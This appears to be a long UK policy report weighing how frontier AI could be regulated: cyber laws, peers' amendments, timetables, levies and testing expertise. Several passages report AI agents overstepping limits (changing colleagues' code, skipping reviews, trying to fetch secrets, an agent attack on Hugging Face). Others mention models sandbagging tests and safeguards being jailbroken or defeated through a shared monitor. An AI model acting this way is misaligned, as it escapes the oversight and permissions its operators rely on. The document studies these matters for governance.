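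Joint regulation can work when the regulators want the same thing. The Treasury has designated five more technology suppliers as critical to the financial system, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA will oversee them together. These regulators have much more in common than the DRCF's members do, since all three want payments and trading to keep running, and the Prudential Regulation Authority is part of the Bank.

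### Twelve regulators for cyber security

The United Kingdom already divides another technical job, enforcing the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS regime), among twelve regulators. The regulations require organisations that run essential services, including energy, transport, water, health and digital infrastructure, to manage the risks to their computer systems and report serious incidents. The regulators mostly enforce these rules in the sectors they know. Ofcom covers digital infrastructure, such as the exchanges where internet networks connect, and the Information Commission covers cloud services, search engines and online marketplaces.

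The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives all these regulators technical advice but doesn't enforce the rules. AISI could play much the same role for frontier AI, as the one expert body supporting whichever regulators have the legal powers.

Dividing companies among regulators by sector makes sense for cyber security. A water inspector knows which pump failures would cut off a city's water, and most companies have only one regulator. Frontier AI can't be divided in the same way, because a hospital, an airport and a water company may all use the same model.

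The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would expand the NIS regime to cover data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and "critical suppliers" that essential services depend on. Regulated organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

Ofcom would become the operational regulator for data centres. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the rules would apply to data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for its own IT. Ofcom would therefore regulate many of the buildings in Britain where developers train and run models. It could penalise an operator whose poor security let thieves steal a model's weights. That would be useful for frontier safety, but Ofcom would still have no power over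 what the model could do.

Dividing the work is difficult even within cyber security. When a cloud provider runs its own data centres, the Information Commission could enforce one set of duties for the cloud service and Ofcom another for the buildings. Microsoft has asked for an exemption to prevent this. Lord Ravensdale wanted ministers to publish consistent criteria for choosing critical suppliers, so that the 12 regulators wouldn't each develop their own. His amendment is in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers changes peers had proposed by late August.

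### One regulator instead of twelve

Lord Birt, a former director-general of the BBC, proposed replacing the arrangement with an Office for Cyber Resilience. Ministers would have had to establish it within a year of the Act and transfer the 12 regulators' NIS functions to it. The Office would have set security standards, imposed fines and recommended other sectors for regulation. Birt thought the Bill left too much of the economy uncovered. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar body. He would also have required ministers to tell Parliament, before the body took on any function, how it would pay for its staff and keep expertise in each sector.

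The government rejected the single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. A good practical argument for that decision is that the Office would have needed people who understood power stations, hospitals and air traffic control, and most of them already worked for the existing regulators. Moving them would have disrupted enforcement just as the Bill was adding new duties. Birt's case is stronger for attacks that spread between sectors, because 12 regulators may each receive one report and take too long to realise they are looking at the same attack.

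The arguments against Birt's Office apply less to a frontier AI regulator, which would have few existing teams to break up. His Office wouldn't have filled the gap in frontier AI oversight, since most of its work would have been making organisations defend themselves. Another of his amendments came closer to regulating developers. It would have required software companies that supply essential services to join a register and certify their products as "safe when used as directed". A model developer might have had to sign such a certificate, but might not have found that hard, because someone who asks a model for help with a weapon isn't using it as directed.

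### The AI amendments

Other peers tried to use the Bill to regulate AI itself. Their proposals would have given the power to different people:

| Amendment | Who would hold the power | What they could do | Who would be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baroness Kidron's "red lines" | AISI | Approve or refuse AI products before release in the UK | Providers of AI products that count as digital services under the NIS regime |
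| Lord Clement-Jones's AISI clause | AISI | Set standards, inspect, and require a company to suspend a system | Developers and operators of frontier systems that threaten essential services |
| Lord Clement-Jones's shutdown clause | The Secretary of State | Order a shutdown in an emergency | Data centre operators and providers of widely used AI systems |
| Lord Tarassenko's guidance amendment | AISI, alongside the Information Commission | Issue guidance on managing security risks | Digital service providers that rely on AI |

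Lord Tarassenko, an engineering professor at Oxford, made the mildest of these proposals. It would have given AISI's guidance some legal weight, but only with companies that use AI in their services. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes it as one of three amendments on statutory powers for AISI that he proposed after the attack on Hugging Face.

Clement-Jones would have gone much further and made AISI a regulator. He would have let ministers define a frontier system by its computing power, its capabilities or anything else they thought appropriate. But AISI could have used its powers only when a system posed a material risk to the computer systems behind essential services. A model that could help with a biological weapon but not with hacking would probably not have qualified. Kidron listed biological weapons among her red lines, but only where they would "facilitate attacks on critical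 infrastructure". She presumably chose this odd wording because peers can't add a general AI law to a bill about network security, so she had to connect each danger to a computer system.

A bigger problem with Kidron's scheme was that companies would have had to demonstrate that their products were *not capable* of crossing a red line. AISI's staff can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability, but failing to do so doesn't prove that nobody else could. Taken literally, the test would have kept almost every advanced model off the British market. In practice, AISI would have had to decide how much testing was enough, because the amendment set no threshold.

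Alex Sobel first proposed the shutdown clause in the Commons, with the support of 11 MPs and ControlAI, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Clement-Jones then took it up in the Lords. A minister could have used the power only if an AI system had helped to compromise important computer systems and posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and the company could have gone to the High Court. Operators would also have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it, and those who failed to comply could have faced up to two years in prison.

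The government resisted the idea on the grounds that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". That is true of a model running abroad, but it does little to answer ControlAI's narrower point that an attack might come from a data centre in Britain, which ministers could switch off if they had the power to do so and the operator had rehearsed the shutdown.

### The government's clause on AI agents

On 12 October ministers said they would explore strengthening the Bill against AI risks, and a week later they tabled a new clause. The Lords agreed to it on 26 October. The clause is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers will consult industry on the regulations that will set out most of the detail.

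The clause applies when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Jack Miller, an AI security specialist, objects in *Cyber security* that "you can't lose oversight you never had". When his company, HelmGuard, began monitoring its agents, it found them changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and, in one case, trying to fetch secrets from live systems. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where nobody would normally have looked. The company's defences blocked the attempt to fetch secrets, so there was no incident and the clause wouldn't have applied.

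To address part of this problem, Baroness Harding had already proposed requiring companies to report near misses within 72 hours, with a promise that they wouldn't incur extra liability just for reporting one. The government said in its October announcement that it would look at how to identify and report near misses, as HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) noted. But Miller says reporting them under the Bill remains voluntary.

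It isn't clear how often the clause would be used. When Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what it would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Even the attack on Hugging Face might not be covered. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but they attacked an American company from an American company's systems, and the regulations may require some effect on a British service.

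Smith reads the clause much more broadly. She thinks ministers could test companies' platforms, require developers to test their models and penalise those that refuse. She also thinks the clause could reach a foreign developer, because the developer could become a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. She says this could happen even if the customer had only built something on an open-weight model.

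She is right that being foreign wouldn't exempt a developer. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the new rules apply to organisations that serve the UK, wherever they are established. But a developer doesn't automatically become a critical supplier when a regulated organisation uses its model. Under the Bill as ministers introduced it, a regulator has to designate the supplier, which must provide goods or services directly to the regulated organisation and rely on computer systems to do so. It must also be the case that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the essential service badly enough to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life.

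OpenAI could meet this test if the electricity grid came to depend on its service. If the grid operator bought the same model through Microsoft's cloud, the direct supplier would be Microsoft. A developer that published its weights would be harder still to designate, because the grid operator would be running its own copy, which an attack on the developer wouldn't interrupt. Making models isn't enough to bring a developer under the regime, so most would probably stay outside it unless the new regulations create a separate category for them. A model that no essential service uses yet, including one still in training, would be the hardest to cover.

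Smith also worries that the powers will make companies slower to release models in Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. This is better evidence than a few well-known launches, but the delays came before the clause existed, so they can't show how much further delay the clause would cause.

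The clause gives its functions to the Secretary of State rather than to any of the Bill's 12 regulators. Ministers can draw on AISI without waiting for Ofcom or the Information Commission to hire anyone, and they can speak directly to the American government after an attack. But they are also trying to attract investment from the companies they would oversee, which may make them reluctant to ask embarrassing questions. It is also unclear who would do the work, because in law "the Secretary of State" can mean any minister with that title. DCMS now sponsors the Bill, while AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, so the government may well have trouble coordinating its use of the new power at first.

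The Bill isn't yet in force. The Commons completed its main stages on 16 June and sent the Bill to the Lords, who added the agent clause. MPs debated it again in November, and at the start of December ITPro still called it "upcoming". Once it becomes law, ministers will still have to consult on the agent regulations and get them through Parliament before using them to question anyone about an escaped agent.

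## How long each route takes and what it costs

After Parliament passes an Act regulating an industry, companies often have no new duties for a year or more while the regulator hires staff, consults and writes the detailed rules. People who favour extending an existing regulator say it shortens this wait, because the regulator already has offices, lawyers and a payroll. Britain has used both routes since 2018, and the results only weakly support that claim.

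### Five timetables

In three of the five cases below, ministers gave new duties to an existing regulator. Ofcom took on online safety, and the CMA took on regulation of the largest technology companies through its Digital Markets Unit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, took on the safety of high-rise housing in England after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The other two bodies, the Independent Football Regulator and AISI, were new.

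| Case | First proposal | Choice of body | Act | First main duties | First penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online safety (Ofcom) | April 2019 | December 2020 | October 2023 | March 2025 | October 2025 |
| Digital markets (CMA) | March 2019 | November 2020 | May 2024 | June 2026 | None by December 2026 |
| Building Safety Regulator (HSE) | May 2018 | January 2020 | April 2022 | October 2023 | Courts set the fines |
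| Independent Football Regulator (new) | November 2021 | February 2023 | July 2025 | Club licences, planned for the 2027–28 season | None under licensing |
| AISI (new) | April 2023 | November 2023 | None | None | None |

The three extensions took 54, 62 and 47 months from proposal to Act, and the football regulator took 44. The choice of regulator explains very little of this. The Online Safety Bill was slow partly because ministers kept changing what it covered. According to the National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023), they added fraudulent advertising in March 2022, dropped the duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults that November, and announced more amendments the following June. They had expected the Act in February 2023, but it became law in October. The first football bill failed because Rishi Sunak called an election before Parliament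 had passed it. A frontier AI bill could run into the same problems, whichever regulator it named.

Ministers also took time to name an existing regulator. In all three extensions, they confirmed their choice 20 months after the proposal, though they had said after ten months that they were "minded to" appoint Ofcom.

The time after the Act is a better test, because that is when the regulator's own staff and habits matter. Ofcom and the HSE each took 17 months to reach their first main duties. The CMA took 25 because it had to investigate and designate Google before it could write rules for the company. The new football regulator will also take about 25 months if it keeps to its plan. So two of the three existing regulators were about eight months faster than the new one, and the third took about as long.

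### What Ofcom did before the Act

Ofcom took longer than the 17 months suggest, because its staff had begun preparing in 2020. A regulator or unit is in "shadow form" when it hires and prepares before its legal powers begin. By March 2023, seven months before the Act, Ofcom had 346 full-time equivalent staff working on online safety, compared with a total workforce of about 960 three years earlier.

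Ofcom had to recruit many of these people from outside. The National Audit Office says it hired from charities, the National Crime Agency, other regulators, Google and Meta. Ofcom also opened a hub in Manchester and developed five new IT platforms. In 2021–22, 44% of its hires were for corporate roles, to set up the operation. Ofcom's existing corporate staff evidently couldn't absorb a job of this size, even though an existing regulator should save money on this kind of back-office work.

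Preparing early was also expensive:

| Financial year | Ofcom's online safety costs |
|---|---|
| 2020–21 | £2.7 million |
| 2021–22 | £14.7 million |
| 2022–23 | £38.2 million (estimate) |
| 2023–24 | £47.0 million (budget) |
| 2024–25 | £66.0 million (budget) |
| 2025–26 | £72.6 million (budget) |

The first three figures come from the National Audit Office and the rest from Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 2026*. Ofcom had spent about £169 million by the time the first safety duties took effect, two weeks before the end of the 2024–25 financial year. It spent roughly £56 million of that before April 2023. In autumn 2021 it had expected to finish setting up for £111 million, but delays in Parliament added a year and the bill's wider scope meant it needed more staff. By February 2023 it thought it would need more than 450 people, over 100 more than it had estimated in 2020.

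The main drawback of a shadow team is that if the bill is late, the regulator still has to pay people who can't yet do the job it hired them for. Ofcom also told the auditors that further delay might make its new staff lose interest or leave.

Even with all this preparation, Ofcom needed time to consult. It published its draft codes on illegal content two weeks after the Act, closed the consultation in February 2024 and finished the codes that December. Companies then had three months to assess their risks before the duties applied. The longest part of the process was deciding what to do with the responses, which took about 42 weeks, and having administrative departments already in place does not shorten that work. Parliament set a deadline in a late amendment, which gave Ofcom 18 months to produce its codes on illegal content and child safety. Ofcom published the child safety codes just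 before the deadline.

Some duties are taking much longer. Ministers added fraudulent advertising to the bill in March 2022, but Telecompaper's *Ofcom publishes proposals to tackle scam adverts and improve user-to-user platform safety* shows Ofcom consulting on paid-for scam adverts until 2 October 2026. These duties apply only to services that Ofcom has put in special categories. The owner of Wikipedia challenged the rules for those categories in court and lost, but the case delayed Ofcom's register. In its *Communications Act 2003 fourteenth report*, the UK government expects the additional duties on these services to take effect in 2027, five years after fraudulent advertising was added to the bill. Annual transparency reports aren't ready either. In late November 2026, Ofcom's *Our consultation on transparency notices to improve online safety* said companies would get their final notices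 the following year.

In 2023 the auditors thought the whole regime might be operating by 2025, but warned that it could be later. The delay is partly excusable because of the scale of the job. Ofcom had to produce more than 40 codes, registers, reports and pieces of guidance, and its *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* puts the number of companies it regulates at over 100,000. A frontier AI regulator would oversee about ten companies, so a closer comparison is Ofcom's dedicated supervision of the 20 providers it expected to be the largest and riskiest.

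Penalties began in October 2025, seven months after the first safety duties, when Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information. A year later it had opened 41 investigations and issued 11 fines, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*. LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines* puts the total at up to £7 million and the largest fine at £1.35 million. Only two companies had paid. Most of the others had introduced age checks or blocked British users, and Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, considers such changes a better measure of success than the money.

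Foreign companies account for much of the problem. Between April 2025 and June 2026, Ofcom imposed £6.1 million in fines on nine companies that were overseas or didn't say where they were based, according to its *Fines under OSA overseas providers*. It would be easier to collect fines from frontier developers with London offices. But more than six years passed between the white paper and Ofcom's first fine, which suggests that an existing regulator might not punish AI companies soon.

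### The regulator that moved out

The Building Safety Regulator is the clearest case of an extension that went wrong. Judith Hackitt, an engineer and former chair of the HSE, reviewed building safety after the Grenfell fire. In May 2018 she proposed a joint authority of the HSE, fire services and council building inspectors. Ministers decided in January 2020 to put a new regulator inside the HSE, which had decades of experience with chemical plants and other sites where a rare failure can kill many people. The regulator started work in shadow form while ministers prepared the law.

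The building safety regulator met its legal start date. From October 2023 it was an offence to leave an occupied high-rise block unregistered, and developers needed the regulator's approval before starting to build a new one.

A backlog of applications then built up. The regulator had 12 weeks to decide on a new building, but in 2025 developers often waited more than six months, with finance arranged and builders ready. Applications were sometimes poor, and each one needed a team of specialists, who were in short supply.

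In June 2025 ministers announced that they would move the regulator out of the HSE. They brought in new leaders, promised more than 100 extra staff and created a faster process for new buildings. The regulator became a separate body in January 2026, less than four years after the Act had placed it in the HSE. The government had to pass regulations to transfer the regulator's functions, and managers had to deal with contracts, computer systems and a new sponsor department while clearing the backlog.

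A new body would have had to recruit from the same small pool of fire engineers and building inspectors, so these problems can't all be blamed on the HSE. Decisions had begun to speed up before the regulator left the HSE, which suggests that the extra staff and new process mattered more than the move. Ministers also moved it because the public inquiry into the Grenfell fire had recommended a single regulator for the whole construction industry, and a separate body was a step towards that.

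The case suggests that a frontier AI regulator might not be ready on its legal start date. If a law required AI companies to get approval before releasing a model, a shortage of testers would delay releases in the same way.

### The two new bodies

The football regulator came out of a review that former sports minister Tracey Crouch published in November 2021, after several clubs had run into financial trouble. Ministers chose a new body because football had no independent regulator to extend. It too had a shadow team, made up of civil servants in the culture department. The regulator covers only 116 clubs, and the government's assessment put its running costs at roughly £10 million a year, far less than Ofcom's online safety budget. This suggests a small new body can be cheap to run, although testing a frontier model is harder than checking a football club's accounts.

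AISI started much faster than any of the others. Ministers announced its predecessor, a taskforce with £100 million, in April 2023 and turned it into an institute that November. Its staff were testing models by the following spring. They could start this quickly because the institute was part of a government department, which employed and funded them, and because developers agreed to give them access to models. They didn't have to consult anyone about a code or prepare decisions that could survive an appeal.

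AISI is good evidence that the government can hire AI researchers quickly when a Prime Minister wants it to, but not that a new *regulator* can start within seven months.

### What such a small sample can show

Five cases are far too few to average, and they differ in almost every way that could affect speed. Ofcom regulates hobby forums as well as Facebook, the HSE had to deal with thousands of tall buildings, and the CMA must prove that a company is powerful before writing rules for it. Ministers also tend to choose an existing regulator when the new job resembles its present work, so some of the apparent saving may come from the job being easier. The route could explain the eight-month gap between Ofcom and the football regulator, but the subject or Ofcom's head start could equally explain it.

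The cases are more useful for ruling out claims than for supporting them. Using an existing regulator doesn't guarantee a quick start, as the CMA's 25 months show, and the arrangement may not last, as the Building Safety Regulator shows. Neither route produced its main duties within a year of the Act. Anyone who promises a one-year timetable for frontier AI should have to explain which step would be faster.

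A frontier regulator could probably save the most time on writing codes. It would need far fewer documents than Ofcom did, and its first code could concentrate on a handful of companies, most of which already publish their own safety policies. But those companies would have plenty of money for lawyers and good reasons to argue about every definition.

### A timetable from mid-2027

The dates below are based on Parliament passing a frontier AI Act on 1 July 2027. This is optimistic, because the next King's Speech is unlikely before late 2027, so the government would have to fit the bill into the present session. A later Act would push all the dates back.

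Some duties, such as answering information notices or reporting serious incidents, could apply almost at once because Parliament can write them into the Act itself, without waiting for a code. Ofcom's power to demand information took effect less than three months after the Online Safety Act became law, and more than a year before the first safety duties. A host regulator could probably start questioning developers in September 2027, while a new body would first need a board, which might take until January 2028.

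Duties that depend on a code would take longer. This projection assumes that:

- A host with a shadow team opens its consultation two months after the Act. A new body with one needs six months, because ministers must appoint a board that can legally take decisions.
- Without a shadow team, the host needs six months to recruit people and write the draft, and the new body needs twelve.
- The consultation lasts ten weeks and the regulator takes another 23 weeks to decide, which was Ofcom's average for online safety in 2025–26.
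- Parliament and the companies then need three months before the duty applies.

| Route | Consultation opens | Code ready | Duty enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulator, prepared | September 2027 | April 2028 | July 2028 |
| New body, prepared | January 2028 | August 2028 | November 2028 |
| Existing regulator, unprepared | January 2028 | August 2028 | November 2028 |
| New body, unprepared | July 2028 | February 2029 | May 2029 |

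The existing regulator would be four months faster than a new body if both have prepared, and six months faster if neither has. These gaps follow from the assumptions about how soon each could consult, and they would be smaller if a new board could start in three months. The two middle rows show that a new body that prepares would be as quick as an existing regulator that doesn't.

The code could easily take longer than this. If the regulator took 42 weeks, as Ofcom did for its first codes on illegal content, every duty would start more than four months later, a delay about as long as the gap between the two prepared routes. At Ofcom's pace, a prepared host would not issue its first fine until early 2029. An unprepared new body would bring its first duty into force only shortly before the next general election, which must take place by August 2029, and a new government might want to change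 the whole arrangement.

Ministers could therefore save a good deal of time by starting a shadow team before they settle every clause of the bill. This is easier with an existing regulator, which can legally employ people and sign a lease. Treasury rules also limit what a department can spend on a new public service before Parliament has at least approved the bill in principle. But a team inside the Cabinet Office, next to AISI, could draft a code for either route and transfer to whichever regulator Parliament chose.

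### Who would pay

A levy now funds Ofcom's online safety work. According to Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025), a company must pay if its "qualifying worldwide revenue", which comes from the regulated parts of its services, reaches £250 million a year, unless less than £10 million of revenue comes from UK users. Every paying company is charged the same percentage of its qualifying revenue, which Ofcom calculates by dividing its costs by the payers' combined qualifying revenue. Before setting the final rate, Ofcom expected it to be between 0.02% and 0.03%, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act fees regime kicks off* (2026).

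The government first planned to start the levy in 2024–25, but in November 2025 Kendall (2025) agreed in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act fees threshold and exemptions* to start it in 2026–27. Ofcom sent the first invoices in October 2026. Until then it paid for online safety with money from radio spectrum licences that would otherwise have gone to the Treasury. Its costs and budgets for those six years total about £241 million, which it can recover later through additional fees. Fines go to the Treasury, so Ofcom can't use them to cover these costs.

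Ofcom has an advantage over the other candidates because, if ministers agreed, it could use spectrum money to start work on frontier AI years before a levy existed. A new body would need a government grant, which a tight Budget could delay.

A frontier levy would fall on far fewer companies. If the regulator had 200 staff, they would cost £30 million a year, based on Ofcom's online safety budget, which works out at very roughly £150,000 per member of staff, including overheads. Another £10 million for computing, outside experts and court cases would bring the annual budget to £40 million. AISI would continue to do the testing at the taxpayer's expense.

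Suppose that, of ten developers, two have £40 billion each in relevant worldwide revenue, three have £5 billion each and five have £1 billion each. Their combined revenue would be £100 billion, so the levy would be 0.04% of revenue.

| Company's relevant revenue | Ofcom's online safety fee, at the expected 0.02–0.03% | Frontier levy, at 0.04% | Frontier levy if one £40 billion company leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
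| £40 billion | £8 million to £12 million | £16 million | £26.7 million |
| £5 billion | £1 million to £1.5 million | £2 million | £3.3 million |
| £1 billion | £200,000 to £300,000 | £400,000 | £667,000 |

A company of that size could easily pay any of these sums. The regulator faces a greater risk, because two companies would provide 80% of its income. If one of them stopped selling in Britain, every other company's bill would rise by two-thirds. Charging each company £4 million would make the regulator less dependent on the largest ones, but a developer with £1 billion in revenue would pay ten times as much as under the percentage system.

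If the levy also covered AISI, which costs about £60 million a year, the total would be £100 million and the rate 0.1%. Each of the two largest companies would pay £40 million. That might still be reasonable, but AISI, which tests their models, would then also rely on them for most of its budget.

The broadcasters and phone companies that Ofcom regulates wouldn't help pay for frontier AI oversight if Parliament copied the online safety rules. Under *Part 6 Duties of providers of regulated services* of the Online Safety Act, the fees must cover the cost of online safety work, and any shortfall carries over into the next year's calculation. A frontier AI levy on the same model would fall on the same ten developers whoever collected it. A large regulator would be somewhat safer because it could more easily survive a few months of unpaid invoices, but the other developers would eventually have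 to make up the difference.

Over 40 companies contribute to Ofcom's online safety costs. "A handful of companies" cover the great majority, according to court papers first reported by the BBC and cited in Infobae's *Meta, TikTok y X perdieron en un tribunal de Londres su pelea* (2026). Meta has gone to court over the use of worldwide revenue to set the fee, arguing that the fee isn't tied to what it earns from services in the UK. The High Court had not ruled on that challenge by 30 October, when it decided a separate case about information notices, according to The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog*.

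A frontier levy would probably cause an even harder argument about revenue. If Google uses its best model to improve search results, somebody has to decide how much of its advertising income comes from the model. Ofcom already asks companies to divide mixed revenue on a "just and reasonable" basis, and several of them sent too little evidence with their first notifications. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A young company with a very capable model and no customers would pay nothing, although the regulator might spend months examining the model. Parliament could address this by letting the regulator charge a fixed fee for each model it has to assess and raise the rest of its budget from the levy on revenue.

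## Where the technical expertise would come from

A regulator needs technical experts to tell whether a model is dangerous, even if it has a code, a levy and the power to fine. Most such experts in the British government work at AISI, and the existing regulators have had little reason to hire them.

### What judging a model involves

Testers usually start with what the model can do. AISI tested whether AI helps amateurs with dangerous biology by comparing non-experts who used a model with non-experts who had only the internet. Those with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus from scratch, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A study like that needs volunteers, virologists and a secure laboratory. Hacking tests are easier to repeat, because a computer can check whether the model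 broke in. Models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers wrote poor instructions or gave it the wrong tools. The model may also have detected the test and deliberately underperformed. An inexperienced team would therefore be most likely to err when a low score suggested that the model was safe.

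Testers also attack the safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, a New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. AISI has found a "universal jailbreak", a general way around the safety rules, in every system it has tested. Between two generations of models, the time its staff needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours. Somebody then has to decide whether several hours is enough. That delay would probably stop a curious teenager, but a determined group could spend a month on the problem, and whoever succeeds can post the method online.

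A developer may also submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The developer might claim that the model can't help an amateur build a biological weapon, that a filter would block the attempt anyway, and that the company would notice anyone who got past the filter. A good reviewer looks for weaknesses that these defences share. If one model runs both the filter and the monitoring, for example, the same trick may defeat both.

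Some of the evidence will be secret. When ministers renamed AISI in February 2025, they said it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Publishing a biology test in full could reveal dangerous methods, and judging how serious a result is may require intelligence about who is trying to build what. A regulator would need security-cleared staff to read such material. It might also have to defend a decision with evidence that the company's lawyers couldn't see. British courts can hear secret evidence in closed session, with a security-cleared advocate acting for the excluded side, but this is a slow and contentious way to settle a dispute about a product launch.

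Even excellent staff couldn't certify a model as safe. AISI's directors told the Prime Minister in November that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. The regulator would have to judge how much doubt is acceptable and act on that basis.

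### Who has the people

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its senior scientists have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Its budget of roughly £60 million a year is a little smaller than Ofcom's for online safety, but Ofcom spends much of its money on supervision, policy and enforcement.

AISI can also pay more than most of the civil service. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, much of it as an allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. The big laboratories can still pay far more, so AISI has to attract people in other ways. In an August 2026 advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, it promised "direct lines to No. 10". A researcher who wants to influence policy might find that hard to turn down, and a regulator that kept its distance from ministers couldn't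 offer it.

Ofcom's staff aren't civil servants, which gives it some freedom over pay. The CMA's staff are, so the CMA would probably need the Treasury's agreement to match AISI's allowances. Either regulator would also have to explain to its existing lawyers and economists why some young engineers earned more than they did.

The regulators already employ technical people. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that Ofcom's hiring of machine learning engineers had "very significantly increased", although he gave no number. The CMA has had a data and technology unit for several years, and the Information Commission's staff have spent two years reading developers' data protection assessments. Comparing their headcounts with AISI's would tell us little, because the work is so different. An Ofcom engineer may know how a recommendation system chooses the next video for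 a child, and a CMA data scientist may know how a search engine ranks its own products, but neither job involves finding out whether a model can help someone grow a virus. These staff would learn that work faster than most people, but they would start with much less expertise in it than AISI's staff.

### What has changed since 2024

Doubts about regulators' capacity go back to at least May 2024, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised them and gave Ofcom as an example, because it already had a broad set of new powers to absorb under the Online Safety Act (summarised in Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The MPs wanted regulators to get more money, in amounts agreed with them and matched to the task (Computer Weekly, *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*). They were much happier with AISI, whose team they called "impressive and growing" (Research Professional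 News).

The budgets help to explain the difference. By September 2024 the government had allocated AISI £400 million until the end of the decade, according to the Tony Blair Institute, compared with the £10 million for regulators that the MPs had called insufficient.

In 2022, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed a cheaper remedy. They wanted an independent institution to convene a common hub where regulators could share training, advice and specialists. A small regulator that needs a machine learning expert for three weeks a year can't sensibly employ one, but twenty such regulators could share several. Two years later, Helen Margetts, who directed the Turing's public policy programme, was still calling for "common capacity and expertise in AI for regulation" in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins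 forces with leading AI figures at the OII*.

Labour has since created a Regulatory Innovation Office, which helps regulators update their rules and speed up approvals, and Narayan told the human rights committee that it had announced a fund for regulators' AI capability. He also said that AISI often speaks to Ofcom, so AISI is already a kind of informal shared laboratory.

The government has been slower to find out what regulators lack. In 2024 the Commons committee welcomed the government's promise to analyse the gaps in regulators' powers. When Dame Chi Onwurah asked in February 2026 whether that analysis was complete, Narayan replied that he had not seen a single analysis covering AI as a whole. He could speak only for his own department's regulators and offered to write to her about the others.

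A shared hub would suit the medicines regulator or the Gambling Commission better than a frontier AI regulator. They need occasional help with many different products, while a frontier regulator would need the same few dozen specialists all year, often at short notice.

### Three ways to supply the science

The regulator could build its own laboratory. Its testers would then work for the people who made the decision, and no other department could set their priorities. But the laboratory would recruit from the same small group of people as AISI, and the easiest way to fill it would be to hire AISI's staff. Thirty experienced testers would be close to a third of AISI's technical team, if that team is still not much above 100. If the regulator failed to attract experienced testers, its laboratory staff might mostly read the companies' own test results. Developers would also have to trust two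 British institutions with their unreleased models, which would increase the risk of theft.

AISI could run the tests and leave enforcement to the regulator. This would be by far the quickest arrangement, since AISI already has the staff, the equipment and a working relationship with the companies. But the regulator would depend on a unit that answers to ministers. If the Cabinet Office wanted AISI to spend the spring preparing for a G20 meeting, the regulator's request could have to wait. A minister trying to win over an AI company could delay an awkward test, even if the regulator itself remained independent. AISI also advises developers on how to fix their safeguards, so it might later have to tell the regulator whether its own advice worked.

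AISI's evidence could also fall short of what a regulator needs. Researchers who find a worrying behaviour want to understand it and move on to the next model, but a regulator that may end up in court needs a record of exactly which version they tested, what instructions it received and how often it showed the behaviour. AISI's scientists would have to work more slowly on some tests and be willing to face cross-examination. A written agreement on deadlines and record-keeping would help. So would a small technical team inside the regulator to question AISI's conclusions, because the regulator would otherwise have to accept whatever AISI sent.

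Outside evaluators could do the testing and report to the regulator, much as skilled persons report to Ofcom. The Tony Blair Institute favours a market in such assessments, with AISI setting the standards. The regulator could then use specialists from several countries without employing any of them. But a market gives developers a reason to look for the most lenient evaluator, as banks did with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Few firms can do the work, and most of their staff won't have clearance for secret material. The firms also depend on developers for access, and the Society for Computers & Law reports that MPs on the business committee heard this isn't guaranteed.

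For the first few years, testing by AISI looks the most workable of the three options, because the other two need people who mostly aren't available yet. Outside evaluators could take over the routine tests as the market grew. This applies equally to Ofcom and a new body. Ofcom's engineers might help it make slightly better use of AISI's work, but it would still need AISI.

### Candour and power

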